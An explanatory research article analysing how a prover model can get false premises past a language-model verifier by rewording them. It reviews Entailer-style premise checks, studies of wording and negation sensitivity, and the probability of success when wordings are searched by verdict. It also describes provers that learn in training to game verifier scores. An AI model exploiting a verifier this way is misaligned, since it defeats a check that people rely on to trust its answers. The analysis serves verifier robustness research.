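# How a prover can reword false premises until a language model verifier accepts them

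## How a language model checks premises, and what a prover gains by rewording them

Some question-answering systems built on large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text) return an argument along with the answer. The argument is a few plain sentences, called premises, from which the answer should follow. The prover, a model or search procedure, writes the argument, and a language model called the verifier accepts or rejects it. The prover gains when the verifier accepts the argument.

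The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from the theory of interactive proofs in computer science, where a verifier should have two properties. Soundness means that no prover can make the verifier accept a false conclusion, except with small probability. Completeness means that a prover can convince the verifier of true conclusions. A program that checks formal mathematics gets its soundness from fixed rules, but a language model judges sentences without such rules, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. If the model's verdict shifts with the wording, a prover may get a false premise accepted just by rewording it.

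### Two questions about every argument

Such an argument usually takes the form of an entailment tree, which Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024) describe in *From Models to Microtheories* as the natural-language counterpart of a proof tree. The root is the statement to prove, the leaves are the statements the argument starts from, and each step combines a few statements into a new one. A one-step tree might derive "a suit of armor conducts electricity" from "a suit of armor is made of metal" and "metals conduct electricity". A deeper tree would also support one of those premises with further premises.

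A tree can fail because a leaf premise is false or because a step does not hold, so the verifier runs two checks. The premise check tests whether a single premise is true. The entailment check tests whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true, regardless of whether they are. Only the premise check can reject the argument that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs, since the conclusion follows from the premises. The entailment check is needed to reject the argument that new leaves begin to grow in the fall because old leaves begin to fall then and new leaves begin to grow. Those premises have no serious errors, but the conclusion does not follow from them.

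A valid argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one false premise. So a prover arguing for a false conclusion has to get either an invalid step past the entailment check or a false premise past the premise check.

Arguments for wrong answers can pass when nobody checks whether their premises are true. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) graded about 1,000 one-step arguments that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had written, some for right answers and some for wrong ones. On school science questions, the graders also judged whether the premises were true, and they rated no argument for a wrong answer sufficient. On questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia, they skipped that judgement and rated some arguments for wrong answers sufficient, because the premises would have established those answers if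 they had been true. Of the arguments graded for factuality, 28% had at least one false premise, even though the models that wrote them were not rewarded for getting false premises accepted.

The two checks are less separate in practice than in theory. Entailment between ordinary sentences has no fully formal definition, and the models that judge it learn from examples. *BaRDa* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023) measured factual accuracy and reasoning separately on 3,000 entailments that mix true and false statements. GPT-4 scored 87.1 on factual accuracy and 79.2 on reasoning. Between GPT-3 (davinci) and GPT-3.5, the factual score rose from 80.6 to 82.6 while the reasoning score fell from 78.0 to 71.8, so progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other. These models are old, and their exact scores matter less than the gap between the two abilities. *How Language Models Conflate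 Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) finds that models confuse whether an argument is valid with whether it is plausible. If sounding plausible also makes an argument more likely to be judged valid, a well-chosen wording could help a prover on both checks.

### How Entailer scores a proof

The design goes back to *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022), a system from the Allen Institute for AI. A single model with 11 billion parameters writes premises that might entail a hypothesis, scores whether a sentence is true, and scores whether the step from premises to hypothesis holds. The prover and verifier are therefore the same network with different inputs. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from the probability the model gives to the output "true" or "false". The verifier accepts a sentence or step that scores above 0.5.

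Tafjord and colleagues say that a model "believes" X if it answers "yes" to the question "Is X true?". They take this definition from earlier work on *BeliefBank* (2021), where a belief is a sentence with a true-or-false label and a number for its strength. They call the definition syntactic and mention a stricter one that they did not adopt, under which the model would also have to say yes to paraphrases of X and to its implications. In Entailer, a belief is therefore tied to one particular string of words rather than to the proposition, meaning what the words claim about the world. The paper likewise calls a chain "truthful" if the model affirms its sentences, whether or not they are true.

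To support a hypothesis H, Entailer samples several candidate sets of premises, six in its best configuration, with settings that make the samples diverse. It scores every premise and every step, and throws out any candidate in which a single score falls below 0.5. Each survivor then gets a one-step score:

score(H) = s(p₁) × s(p₂) × … × s(pₙ) × e(P ⊢ H)

s(pᵢ) is the truth score of premise i, and e(P ⊢ H) is the score of the step from the premises P to H. Entailer picks the candidate with the highest product. It then tries to prove each premise in the same way, to a depth of at most three, and keeps a sub-argument only if it gives more confidence than the model's direct verdict on that premise. It runs this procedure once for each answer option and chooses the option with the best proof.

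Because no factor exceeds 1, the product can't be higher than its lowest factor, so one doubtful premise gives an otherwise perfect proof a low score. This protects well against carelessness, but it also means that a prover with one bad premise has only one score to raise. Recursion can also help raise that score. If a doubtful premise scores above 0.5, a sub-argument whose own premises score better can increase its score.

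This procedure already involves some selection by the verifier's score, though no hostile intent. On a question with four options, six samples per option make 24 candidate steps at the top level, 18 of which support wrong answers. If the model overrates a false premise in one of those 18, picking the highest score favours that candidate. The pressure is mild, because six is a small number and the samples differ mainly in what they claim, with only incidental differences in wording. In the tests, sampling six proofs gave slightly better accuracy than taking the first one generated, so with six samples the score still favoured the truth more often than not.

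### What the tests found

On two sets of multiple-choice questions, OBQA and QuaRTz, the proof-based answers in the best configuration were right 75.2% and 75.4% of the time. The same model answering directly, with no proof, was right 75.2% and 74.1% of the time. Tafjord and colleagues take this to mean that the system can explain its answers without losing accuracy, which is fair. It also means that checking premises one by one did not make the answers noticeably more reliable.

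Six annotators from the institute then reviewed proofs for 100 OBQA questions. They judged about 90% of the premises correct, marked nearly all the rest "unsure", and marked only one "not correct". This is weaker evidence for the premise check than it seems, because all 100 proofs supported correct answers. True premises usually exist for a true conclusion, so the model can prove it without false ones. Judging soundness requires the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of false premises that the verifier accepts, and proofs of true conclusions cannot provide it.

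The failure analysis covers the 51 of 500 OBQA questions where the direct answer was right and the proof-based answer was wrong. In 33% of these (about 17 questions), the cause was a false premise that the model had affirmed. One proof concluded that plants in a desert grow closer together, because a desert contains little water and plants crowd together to conserve water as it runs short. The reasoning is valid, but the second premise is false. Faulty reasoning accounted for another 47% of the failures, much of it near-repetition of the conclusion, and flawed questions for 20%. These figures don't give a false-acceptance rate, because the sample contains only failures, and only those that the direct answer avoided. They do show that an ordinary search can find false premises that the model scores highly enough for a wrong answer to beat the right one, even when nobody is trying to mislead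 it.

The paper's limitations section adds that the model may affirm statements that contradict each other, which makes it less clear what the model believes, and that Entailer does nothing about this. A prover can take advantage of the inconsistency by choosing whichever affirmed statement supports its conclusion.

### What later systems kept and what they changed

In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) tried to remove contradictions among a model's beliefs. They kept Entailer's model and its definition of belief and built a graph around each question, with an average of more than 350 nodes, in which every statement is paired with its negation. A constraint solver then flips the true-or-false labels that remove the most conflict for the smallest penalty. Before this step, the model labeled as true the statement that giraffes give live birth and, with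 more confidence, the statement that spiders do. Consistency, the share of rules with accepted premises whose conclusion the system also accepts, rose from between 86% and 88% to about 96% on three datasets, but accuracy barely changed. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, about 30% still resulted from an incorrect belief. In one case, the model was highly confident that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water, so the solver changed a correct verdict to agree with those beliefs. Consistency helps only when the model's confident verdicts are mostly right. The team also had to rescale the model's raw scores because they clustered near 0 and 1. A product of raw scores is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that a proof is correct.

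Entailer's premise check is claim-only, meaning that the verifier judges a sentence from what it learned in training, without evidence. Other groups stopped relying on the model's own knowledge. In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) let the prover choose premises only by their labels from a list it is given. The prover cannot write premises, so it cannot reword them, and the premise check is unnecessary as long as the list is true. However, someone must supply a list that contains the premises the question needs.

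In *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022), the prover writes its own sentences, but every leaf must follow from a fact in a trusted collection, which held about 9,000 science facts in the experiments. A false leaf passes only if it is wrongly matched with a true fact, and that is harder to achieve than a mistaken "yes" from a model asked whether the leaf is true. Wording still matters, because language models judge whether the fact entails the leaf, and the search has to go through hundreds or thousands of candidate steps, compared with a couple of dozen at most in Entailer. NELLIE also steers its generator towards sentence patterns that are more likely to match the collection, which means choosing words to pass the check, though for an honest purpose.

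Newer systems tend to check entailment with a formal solver, a program that decides mechanically whether one formula follows from others. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step of a model's reasoning into logic, tests it with the solver, and uses a language model to supply missing premises. The solver does not reject a false premise such as "the sky is purple", the paper's own example, so a language model judges whether each premise is attributable to the source document or, for common-sense premises, acceptable in context. The judge accepted between 84% and 93% of the common-sense premises, depending on the dataset. *LogicTrack* (2026) also checks every step with a solver while the reasoning is still under way, and it states the background knowledge that a step leaves implicit, such as "a father is a parent".

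*SAFE* (2026) also uses a language model to check both whether premises are true and whether conclusions follow, but it checks factual steps against a passage and only logical steps for validity. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) starts from finished reasoning and uses a model to identify which earlier steps each step depends on, which recovers a tree of premises from running text. These systems keep the same two checks as Entailer. The entailment check has become stricter in systems that use solvers. The premise check is better grounded where it can use a document or a collection of facts, but it has changed little since 2022 for common-sense premises, which a model still reads and labels true or false.

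### A penny and a magnet

Suppose a prover wants the verifier to accept "a magnet attracts a penny", which is false because this penny is solid copper. The argument, adapted from a hypothetical dialogue in the Entailer paper, has two premises: "a penny is made of copper" and "copper is magnetic". All scores below are invented.

| Wording of the false premise | Penny premise | Copper premise | Entailment | Product |
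|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Copper is magnetic" | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Another sentence with the same meaning | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

With the plain wording the argument is hopeless. Entailer would not even rank it, because 0.20 falls under the 0.5 threshold and the candidate goes out at once. Now the prover finds a different sentence for the same claim, one to which the verifier happens to give 0.85. The candidate clears the threshold and its product rises to 0.80. Copper has not changed and neither has the logic. (The entailment score could move as well, since the verifier reads the new sentence there too; the example holds it fixed.)

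Whether 0.80 is enough depends on how the opposing argument scores. Suppose the verifier gives 0.80 to "copper is not magnetic", which is consistent with the 0.20 it gave to the plainly worded opposite. The true argument, that a magnet does not attract a penny, then scores 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.75. The false argument wins by a small margin, and the verifier has affirmed both that copper is not magnetic and, in different words, that it is. The prover has exploited the kind of contradiction that Entailer leaves unhandled.

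The example assumes that such a sentence exists and still makes the same claim. A sentence like "copper interacts with magnetic fields" might score well because it is true, in which case the error is in the step from premises to conclusion.

### When rewording pays

Even if a verifier errs on some wordings, false premises pass only at its ordinary error rate when the prover writes each premise once, without choosing among wordings, and never learns the verdict. The risk grows when the prover gains from acceptance whether or not the premise is true, for example through a reward in training or by surviving a ranking. The prover must also be free to vary the wording, which Creswell and Shanahan's prover is not. Finally, it must learn the verdict or be able to predict it, since otherwise it cannot tell which wordings the verifier accepts. Prediction is easy when the prover and verifier are the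 same model, as in Entailer, or when the prover can run a private copy of the verifier.

Entailer meets all of these conditions weakly, since it ranks by score, samples six times and has access to every score. Its model stays frozen, so nothing it finds on one question carries over to the next. Training removes that limit. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning*, search for trees that a verifier scores highly and then retrain the prover on those above a threshold. They draw premises from a fixed collection and keep only trees for answers they know to be correct, so false premises have few ways to enter. Feng and colleagues use verification results as a reward for fine-tuning, in a system where a language model writes some of the premises. Neither group wanted a prover that exploits wording. But a prover trained this way could learn to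 do so without any intent to deceive, because when two sentences make the same false claim and only one passes the verifier, training rewards the one that passes.

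## How far a model's true-or-false verdict depends on wording

The penny argument worked because a rewording of "copper is magnetic" happened to score 0.85. The simplest way to find out how common such rewordings are is to reword statements without trying to fool the model and see how often its verdict changes. Several groups have run such tests since 2025, with conflicting results. To compare them, it helps to know whether a verdict changed because of chance, the instruction given to the verifier, or the wording of the premise.

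### Chance, instructions and the premise itself

Language models usually produce text by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield "true" on one run and "false" on the next. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation with 50 clinical dilemmas, each offering two medically reasonable recommendations. Twelve models answered every case ten times at a temperature of 1.0, the setting that controls how much chance enters the sampling. The median model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the cases, so repeated runs mostly agree even on questions where doctors disagree. A system can remove most of the remaining chance by setting the temperature to zero or, as Entailer does, by reading the probability of "true" instead of sampling a word.

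The instruction can matter much more. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, gave ten models statements of the form "I believe that X" and then asked "Do I believe that X?". The right answer is always yes, even when X is false, because the question is about the speaker's belief. On false claims introduced by "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain", the models answered correctly 48% of the time. With the same models and claims, adding an instruction that forbade fact-checking raised accuracy to 81%, and adding one that required fact-checking lowered it to 37%.

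The operator of a verifier can fix its instruction and temperature before any argument arrives. A prover could resubmit the same premise in the hope of a different verdict, but the operator can stop this from working by storing the first verdict. The prover still controls the wording of the premise. A study is therefore most informative about what a prover could exploit when it holds the instruction and randomness fixed and varies only that wording.

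### Statements in unfamiliar wording

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to a premise check. The researchers took statements with known truth values, altered how the statements looked, and measured how well ten models still separated the true from the false. The models came from four families (OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3) and had 1 to 70 billion parameters.

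Most of the alterations should not change a statement's meaning. The team added one to five typos, inserted stray punctuation at five densities, reordered clauses in the style of the Star Wars character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), and machine-translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which flips the correct label.

They got a truth score from each model in three ways. P(True) uses the model's own answer. The prompt contains six worked examples, followed by the statement and a question about whether it is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B, so it closely resembles Entailer's truth score. The other two methods replace the answer with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing the statement.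 The linear probe separates true from false with a flat boundary, while the non-linear probe is a small neural network that can use a curved one.

The measure of success is AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct acceptances against false ones at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance.

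To put typos and translations on one scale, Haller and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each altered set of statements was to the model. They used perplexity, which for a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁) )

Here P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token equals that of an even choice among ten tokens. The team checked this measure on OLMo, whose training data is public. Perplexity was lower where the statements' six-token sequences were more frequent in that data, with a correlation of −0.69.

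For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, all three methods started at an AUC of at least 0.96, then fell as perplexity rose. The team measured the fall by the slope of a line fitted through the points. The slope was −0.64 for P(True) and roughly −0.45 for each of the probes, so AUC fell fastest for P(True), the method based on the model's stated answer.

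That ordering doesn't hold for every model. These are slopes from Haller and colleagues on the same simple statements:

| Model | Non-linear probe | Linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.19 |

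In the largest Llama model, the stated answer is the most stable of the three methods, and the slopes for the two Gemma models are nearly flat. A slope can also be flat because the method never separated true from false statements in the first place. The smallest Llama model started at an AUC of only 0.59, so the team left it out of their comparison of model sizes. The slopes are better for comparing methods within a model than for ranking models, because each model's perplexities set its horizontal scale.

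For Llama 3.1 8B, the P(True) slope was generally steeper on harder material. It was −0.78 on OpenBookQA (the OBQA of the Entailer tests), −1.25 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and −1.95 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Each item in these three sets joins a question to a candidate answer, so it is a little less like a plain premise.

A verifier that judges a plainly worded statement correctly may still be unreliable when the statement is reworded. Haller and colleagues tested this by keeping only the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in the ordinary multiple-choice format. The starting AUC was higher on this subset, but the slope was no flatter (−0.67, against −0.59 for P(True) on the full set). Familiar topics did not hold up better either. Performance on history questions started well and fell steeply, though these questions are also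 unusually long. Performance on electrical engineering questions, which started with higher perplexity, fell little.

Translation hardly raised perplexity, yet it lowered the non-linear probe's AUC more than the pattern for typos would predict. Protecting a verifier by rejecting high-perplexity premises would therefore miss some troublesome wordings.

The test shows that scores for truth depend on surface form, in a set-up very like a claim-only check. It is weaker evidence of how much a prover could gain by rewording, because a prover would normally write fluent English and a spelling checker would catch most typos. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that natural rewordings would be a better test, but that it is hard to generate them automatically while preserving the meaning. A lower AUC also doesn't show whether more true statements were rejected or more false ones accepted, and only the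 second would help a prover.

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, used natural rewordings of about 600 school science questions. Two models with 7 billion parameters took turns, one rewriting the question and the other answering it at temperature zero, with the answer options unchanged. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points, with Mistral's score on the easier set, for example, dropping from 84% to 74%. Some answers changed from wrong to right, so more answers changed than the net loss suggests. But manual inspection found that some rewrites had added or dropped information, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers to a different question.

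### Reading the activations instead of the answer

A premise check that probes a model's internal state may not be more stable than one that relies on its stated verdict. In Llama 3.1 8B, both probes became worse at separating true statements from false ones as the wording became less familiar. In the 70B model, the probes lost this separation faster than the stated answer did.

The probes also had an advantage that a working verifier wouldn't have. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of the data, so the probe for statements with typos had already learned from statements with typos. They did this to test whether the information could still be read from the model. (They chose the network layer using the original statements, so another layer might have done somewhat better.) A verifier in use has a single probe, trained on whatever sentences its builders collected,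 and has to judge sentences that the prover wrote. It can fail if the new wording causes the model to lose information, and also if the probe's boundary doesn't fit that wording.

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) tested the second risk in a related setting. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two variants of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and trained a linear probe on their activations to tell the two variants apart. The probe's AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions. It dropped to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of questions from the same collection, whether the paraphrasing changed the vocabulary, changed the sentence structure, or translated the question into another language and back.

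This result is weak support for the point about premises, because the probe separates an honestly trained model from a dishonestly trained one, not true statements from false ones. The same probes also worked almost perfectly on MMLU exam questions for four of the five models, with an AUC above 0.99, though those questions surely share less wording with the originals than paraphrases would. Zolfaghari attributes the failure to surface phrasing, but phrasing alone doesn't easily explain why a probe would work on new subjects and fail on rewordings.

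The probes clearly did better than the model's answer only on negation. In Llama 3.1 8B, Haller and colleagues found that P(True) separated true from false statements noticeably less well when the statements were negated, while both probes were unaffected. Again, though, the probes had been trained on negated statements. Haller and colleagues discuss earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann, which found that similar probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones.

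### Negation and belief verbs

A prover can easily write a false premise by adding "not" to a true one, as in "Madrid is not the capital of Spain." A verifier that gives too little weight to "not" would judge this premise by the true sentence it negates, and so could accept it.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models often give negation too little weight. They took questions from six benchmarks and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", producing questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, even though the negation made that answer wrong. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%.

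The model repeated its original answer more often when it had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the network handles the word "not", which weakens the original answer and promotes another of the same type, such as a different city. If the original answer has strong support, the weakening isn't enough to change the output. So a model most often ignores the negation on the facts it has learned best, where a verifier should be most reliable.

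These were open questions, which require the model to come up with an alternative. Labelling a negated sentence true or false is easier, so the percentages don't transfer to a premise check. But the drop in P(True) suggests that some of the difficulty with negation does, at least in a model with 8 billion parameters. That difficulty would also affect systems like the one built by Kassner and colleagues, which pairs every statement with its negation and uses each verdict to correct the other.

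The words that introduce a claim can also affect the verdict. Nguyen and Salim varied the verb in their belief questions across 18 expressions and compared accuracy on true and false claims. With "I vaguely remember that X", the models' accuracy was 50 points higher when X was true than when it was false. With "I believe", it was 28 points higher, and with "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points lower. Varying the stated confidence between 0% and 80% made little difference, but at "100% confident", accuracy on false claims dropped sharply in all five of the largest models.

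Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to models answering the wrong question. The models check whether X is true when they should report whether the speaker believes it. In a sample of written-out reasoning, 43% of responses mainly checked the facts, and on false claims those responses were right only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. A premise check is supposed to check the facts, so these errors are not false acceptances. The narrower lesson for verifiers is that a few words of framing can change which question a model answers. A prover who may add such words to a premise gains some influence over which question the verifier answers, although the added words can also change the claim.

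### Verdicts that survived rewording

Other studies found that rewording hardly changed models' judgements. Chandak and colleagues tested whether their models' consistency depended on how the cases were written. They rewrote the ethically important sentences in each case at five intensities, changing from 20% to 100% of the words, and compared the decisions of three frontier models (among the most capable available) before and after. On average, fewer than 9% of decisions changed at any intensity. Rerunning the original cases unchanged altered 3% of decisions, so a good part of the change is due to chance. Heavier rewording changed slightly more decisions. This trend was statistically detectable (p = 0.002) but explained less than 0.3% of the variation.

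In the same experiment, the team also reversed the values in those sentences, which changed their meaning, and 23% of decisions changed. Chandak and colleagues reasonably read the contrast with rewording as evidence that the models respond more to meaning than to phrasing. But the other 77% of decisions stayed the same, apparently because they rested on the rest of the case. A decision that depends little on a sentence will also depend little on how it is worded. A premise check is different because the verifier has only the sentence to judge.

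Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether rewording changes how models judge Moorean sentences. These sentences, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, have the form "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert them together. The team built such sentences from 200 everyday propositions and asked twelve models whether a speaker who sincerely said each one made sense. They averaged the answers over five versions of the question, which reduces the influence of any one instruction. They then tested five variants of the sentences, three that reworded the second half and two that inserted extra material between the halves. Averaged within each model family, the models accepted the changed sentences no more often than the originals.

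A prover benefits when the verifier accepts a false premise, and on average rewording did not increase acceptance. There were some exceptions. Gemma 31B and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted "but I don't think it is" more often than the original when they answered without a reasoning step. K2 32B accepted all three paraphrases more often than the original when it did reason.

Judging a Moorean sentence, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe it is", also differs from judging a factual claim, because a reader can spot the flaw without knowing whether it is raining. Zheng and colleagues found signs that the models apply a remembered rule. Haiku and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Such a rule covers every wording that a model recognises as Moorean, whereas no similar rule settles whether copper is magnetic.

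### What might explain the difference

Model strength is the most obvious factor that may explain the difference, since the clinical study used frontier models, while the 10-point drop came from a model with 7 billion parameters. Comparisons within single studies give this some support. Among the Gemma 3 models that Yoon and colleagues tested, the share of answers that correctly changed under negation rose from 39% at 4 billion parameters to 63% at 27 billion. In the tests by Haller and colleagues, the P(True) slope was clearly better for Llama 3.1 70B than for 8B on simple statements and on MMLU, but it improved only from −0.78 to −0.73 on OpenBookQA and got slightly worse on TruthfulQA.

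A model's strength can't fully explain how much its verdicts depend on wording. Claude Sonnet 5, released years after the smaller open models in these tests, did no better on negation than Gemma 3 27B, and some small models handled Moorean sentences well. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) also report in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* that rewording the answer options shifts multiple-choice scores in open models of 70 and 120 billion parameters. However, they chose the best-scoring wording for each option, so their results don't measure the effect of ordinary rewording.

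The task seems to matter at least as much. Judgements were stable when the model assessed long cases with plenty of redundant information, or formal flaws covered by a general rule. The unstable judgements were mostly about facts that a model had to recall from a short text. A premise check that shows the verifier only the claim belongs with this second group, so the clinical figures offer little reassurance about it.

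However, Haller and colleagues might have found much smaller losses with fluent paraphrases. They chose typos and Yoda's word order because these are further from normal English than anything a careful paraphraser would write. In the clinical study, paraphrases that replaced up to all the words in the sentences concerned still changed few decisions.

Some of these studies compare model sizes or datasets under the same alterations, but none measures how many short false statements a frontier model accepts when each is written in several fluent wordings. A fair guess from this evidence is that a strong verifier gives the same verdict on most ordinary rewordings of most premises, though negation is a likely weak spot.

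### Why a low average doesn't limit the worst wording

Suppose that guess is right, and that a verifier accepts only 9% of the ordinary wordings of false premises, a figure borrowed from the clinical study for illustration. With 100 false premises and 100 wordings of each, it accepts 900 of the 10,000 sentences. These could be spread across the premises in very different ways.

Suppose a verifier is tested on 100 false premises, each worded 100 ways, and accepts 9% of the wordings. It might accept every wording of nine premises and no wording of the other 91, in which case it is mistaken about nine facts and rewording doesn't help the prover. Or it might accept nine wordings of each premise, in which case a prover who finds those wordings can support any conclusion that needs one of the premises. Telling these cases apart requires separate results for each premise across many wordings, but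 the studies above mostly report averages over whole datasets or model families.

An average also covers only the wordings that someone tried. Zheng and colleagues used five changed forms and Chandak and colleagues used five intensities of rewriting, and both teams chose these without regard to the verdicts. A wording that an ordinary paraphraser would produce once in ten thousand attempts barely affects an average over ordinary paraphrases. A prover can still use that wording, and if it chooses among wordings by their verdicts, its success depends on the best-scoring wording rather than the typical one.

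Flip rates are also limited because they count verdict changes in both directions. Wrongly rejecting a clumsy rewording of a true premise reduces a verifier's completeness but not its soundness. Soundness suffers only when the verifier starts accepting false premises after they are reworded. These cases could make up very few of the changes in a 9% flip rate, or all of them.

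## How searching over wordings turns occasional errors into reliable acceptance

A prover that sees the verifier's verdicts can keep rewording a false premise until the verifier accepts it. Simple probability gives a first estimate of how often this works. The estimate depends heavily on how the verifier's errors are spread across premises, and an experiment on fact-checking models from 2026 lets us check it.

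### The chance that one wording passes

Suppose the verifier accepts each wording of a false premise with probability p. Suppose also that its errors are independent, so that one verdict is no help in guessing the next. A single wording then fails with probability 1 − p, and all n wordings fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The prover succeeds in every other case:

P(at least one of n wordings passes) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

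With p = 0.02 and n = 50, the chance that every wording fails is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so the prover succeeds about 64% of the time even though the verifier is right about 98% of the wordings. The prover needs 35 wordings for an even chance of success and 149 for a 95% chance.

When the verifier's error rate p is small, the chance that it accepts at least one of n wordings depends almost entirely on the product of n and p. If the error rate is a tenth as high, the prover therefore needs about ten times as many wordings for the same chance of success. The search can still succeed unless the prover runs out of wordings or the operator limits the number of tries.

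### How the errors are spread

The formula applies to one premise with a known p. Putting an average over many premises into it can give a badly wrong answer. The correct calculation works out the chance for each premise separately and then takes the mean:

share of false premises that pass = average over premises i of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

The three invented verifiers below each accept 2% of all wordings of false premises. Each entry is the share of false premises with at least one accepted wording.

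| How the errors are spread | 1 wording | 5 wordings | 15 wordings | 50 wordings | 200 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every premise passes at a rate of 0.02 | 2% | 9.6% | 26% | 64% | 98% |
| 20% of premises pass at a rate of 0.10, the rest never | 2% | 8.2% | 16% | 20% | 20% |
| 2% of premises always pass, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the second row, 50 tries get almost every vulnerable premise accepted, and further tries don't help with the other 80%, which have no wording that passes. In the third row, rewording doesn't help. Differences between premises can only lower the result below what the average rate predicts, so the simple formula gives an upper bound for repeated draws of the same kind of rewording.

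Testing five wordings per premise separates the third verifier from the others but barely distinguishes the first two from each other. The gap between 64% and 20% appears only after testing dozens of wordings.

The 20% ceiling gives less protection than it seems to, because an argument for a false conclusion needs a false premise, but usually any of several will do. Suppose the prover can build ten arguments for the same conclusion, each with a different false premise, and tries 50 wordings of each. If each premise independently has a 20% chance of being accepted in at least one wording, the chance that at least one premise gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The chances are probably correlated for premises on the same topic, so the real figure would be lower. Entailer's sampling already tries different premises to a small extent.

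### Premises that pass only after many tries

A search also changes what an acceptance is worth as evidence. Suppose half of the premises that a prover submits are true. The verifier accepts any wording of a true premise with probability 0.8 and any wording of a false one with probability 0.02, and the prover rewords each premise until it passes. For a premise that first passes on try n, Bayes' rule gives

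odds of false to true = (0.02 / 0.8) × (0.98 / 0.2)ⁿ⁻¹

The first factor comes from the final acceptance, which favours truth by 40 to 1. The second comes from the earlier rejections, each of which multiplies the odds of falsehood by 4.9. A premise accepted on the first try has a 2% probability of being false. That probability rises to 38% on the third try and 94% on the fifth. If the verifier is given only the final wording, it treats all these premises alike.

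The curve would be gentler for real verifiers. They reject some true premises in almost every wording, because the fact is obscure or the model has learned it wrongly, so those premises, like false ones, pass only after many rewordings, if at all. But a long run of rejections is still evidence that a premise is false, as long as true premises generally pass more easily than false ones.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, derive a closely related effect for mathematical solutions and call it false-positive amplification. They study a training method in which a model attempts each problem N times, an automatic verifier marks the attempts, and the model then learns from a passing attempt paired with a failing one. Let α be the chance that an attempt is correct and ε the chance that the verifier passes an incorrect one. If the verifier passes every correct attempt, the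 overall pass rate is

ρ = α + (1 − α)ε

and the share of passing attempts that are actually wrong is

Ψ = (1 − α)ε / ρ

N appears in neither formula, but it determines which problems enter the training data. When N is small, a problem that the model rarely solves yields no passing attempt and drops out. Raising N brings such problems in, but a problem with one passing attempt has an observed pass rate of only 1/N. If that rate is close to ε, the verifier's mistakes could account for most of the passes, even if the model has no real ability on the problem.

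If ε = 0.05, for example, the estimated chance that the passing solution is wrong is 5% for a problem that passed once in two attempts. The estimate rises to 16% for one pass in four attempts, 37% for one in eight and 79% for one in sixteen. From twenty attempts on, it is 100%, an artefact of using a single best guess for α. Rao and colleagues also prove a version that averages over the possible values of α, in which the expected share of wrong solutions still rises with every increase in N.

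They then tested the prediction. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, attempted each problem up to eight times, and the verifier checked only whether the final answer matched the reference. Three mathematicians with PhDs judged 300 passing solutions without knowing how many attempts it had taken to get both a pass and a fail on each problem. They found fault with 28% of the solutions where it took two attempts, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Each group contained only 100 solutions and each solution had one judge, so the increase from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the increase from 28% to 49% is too large for that.

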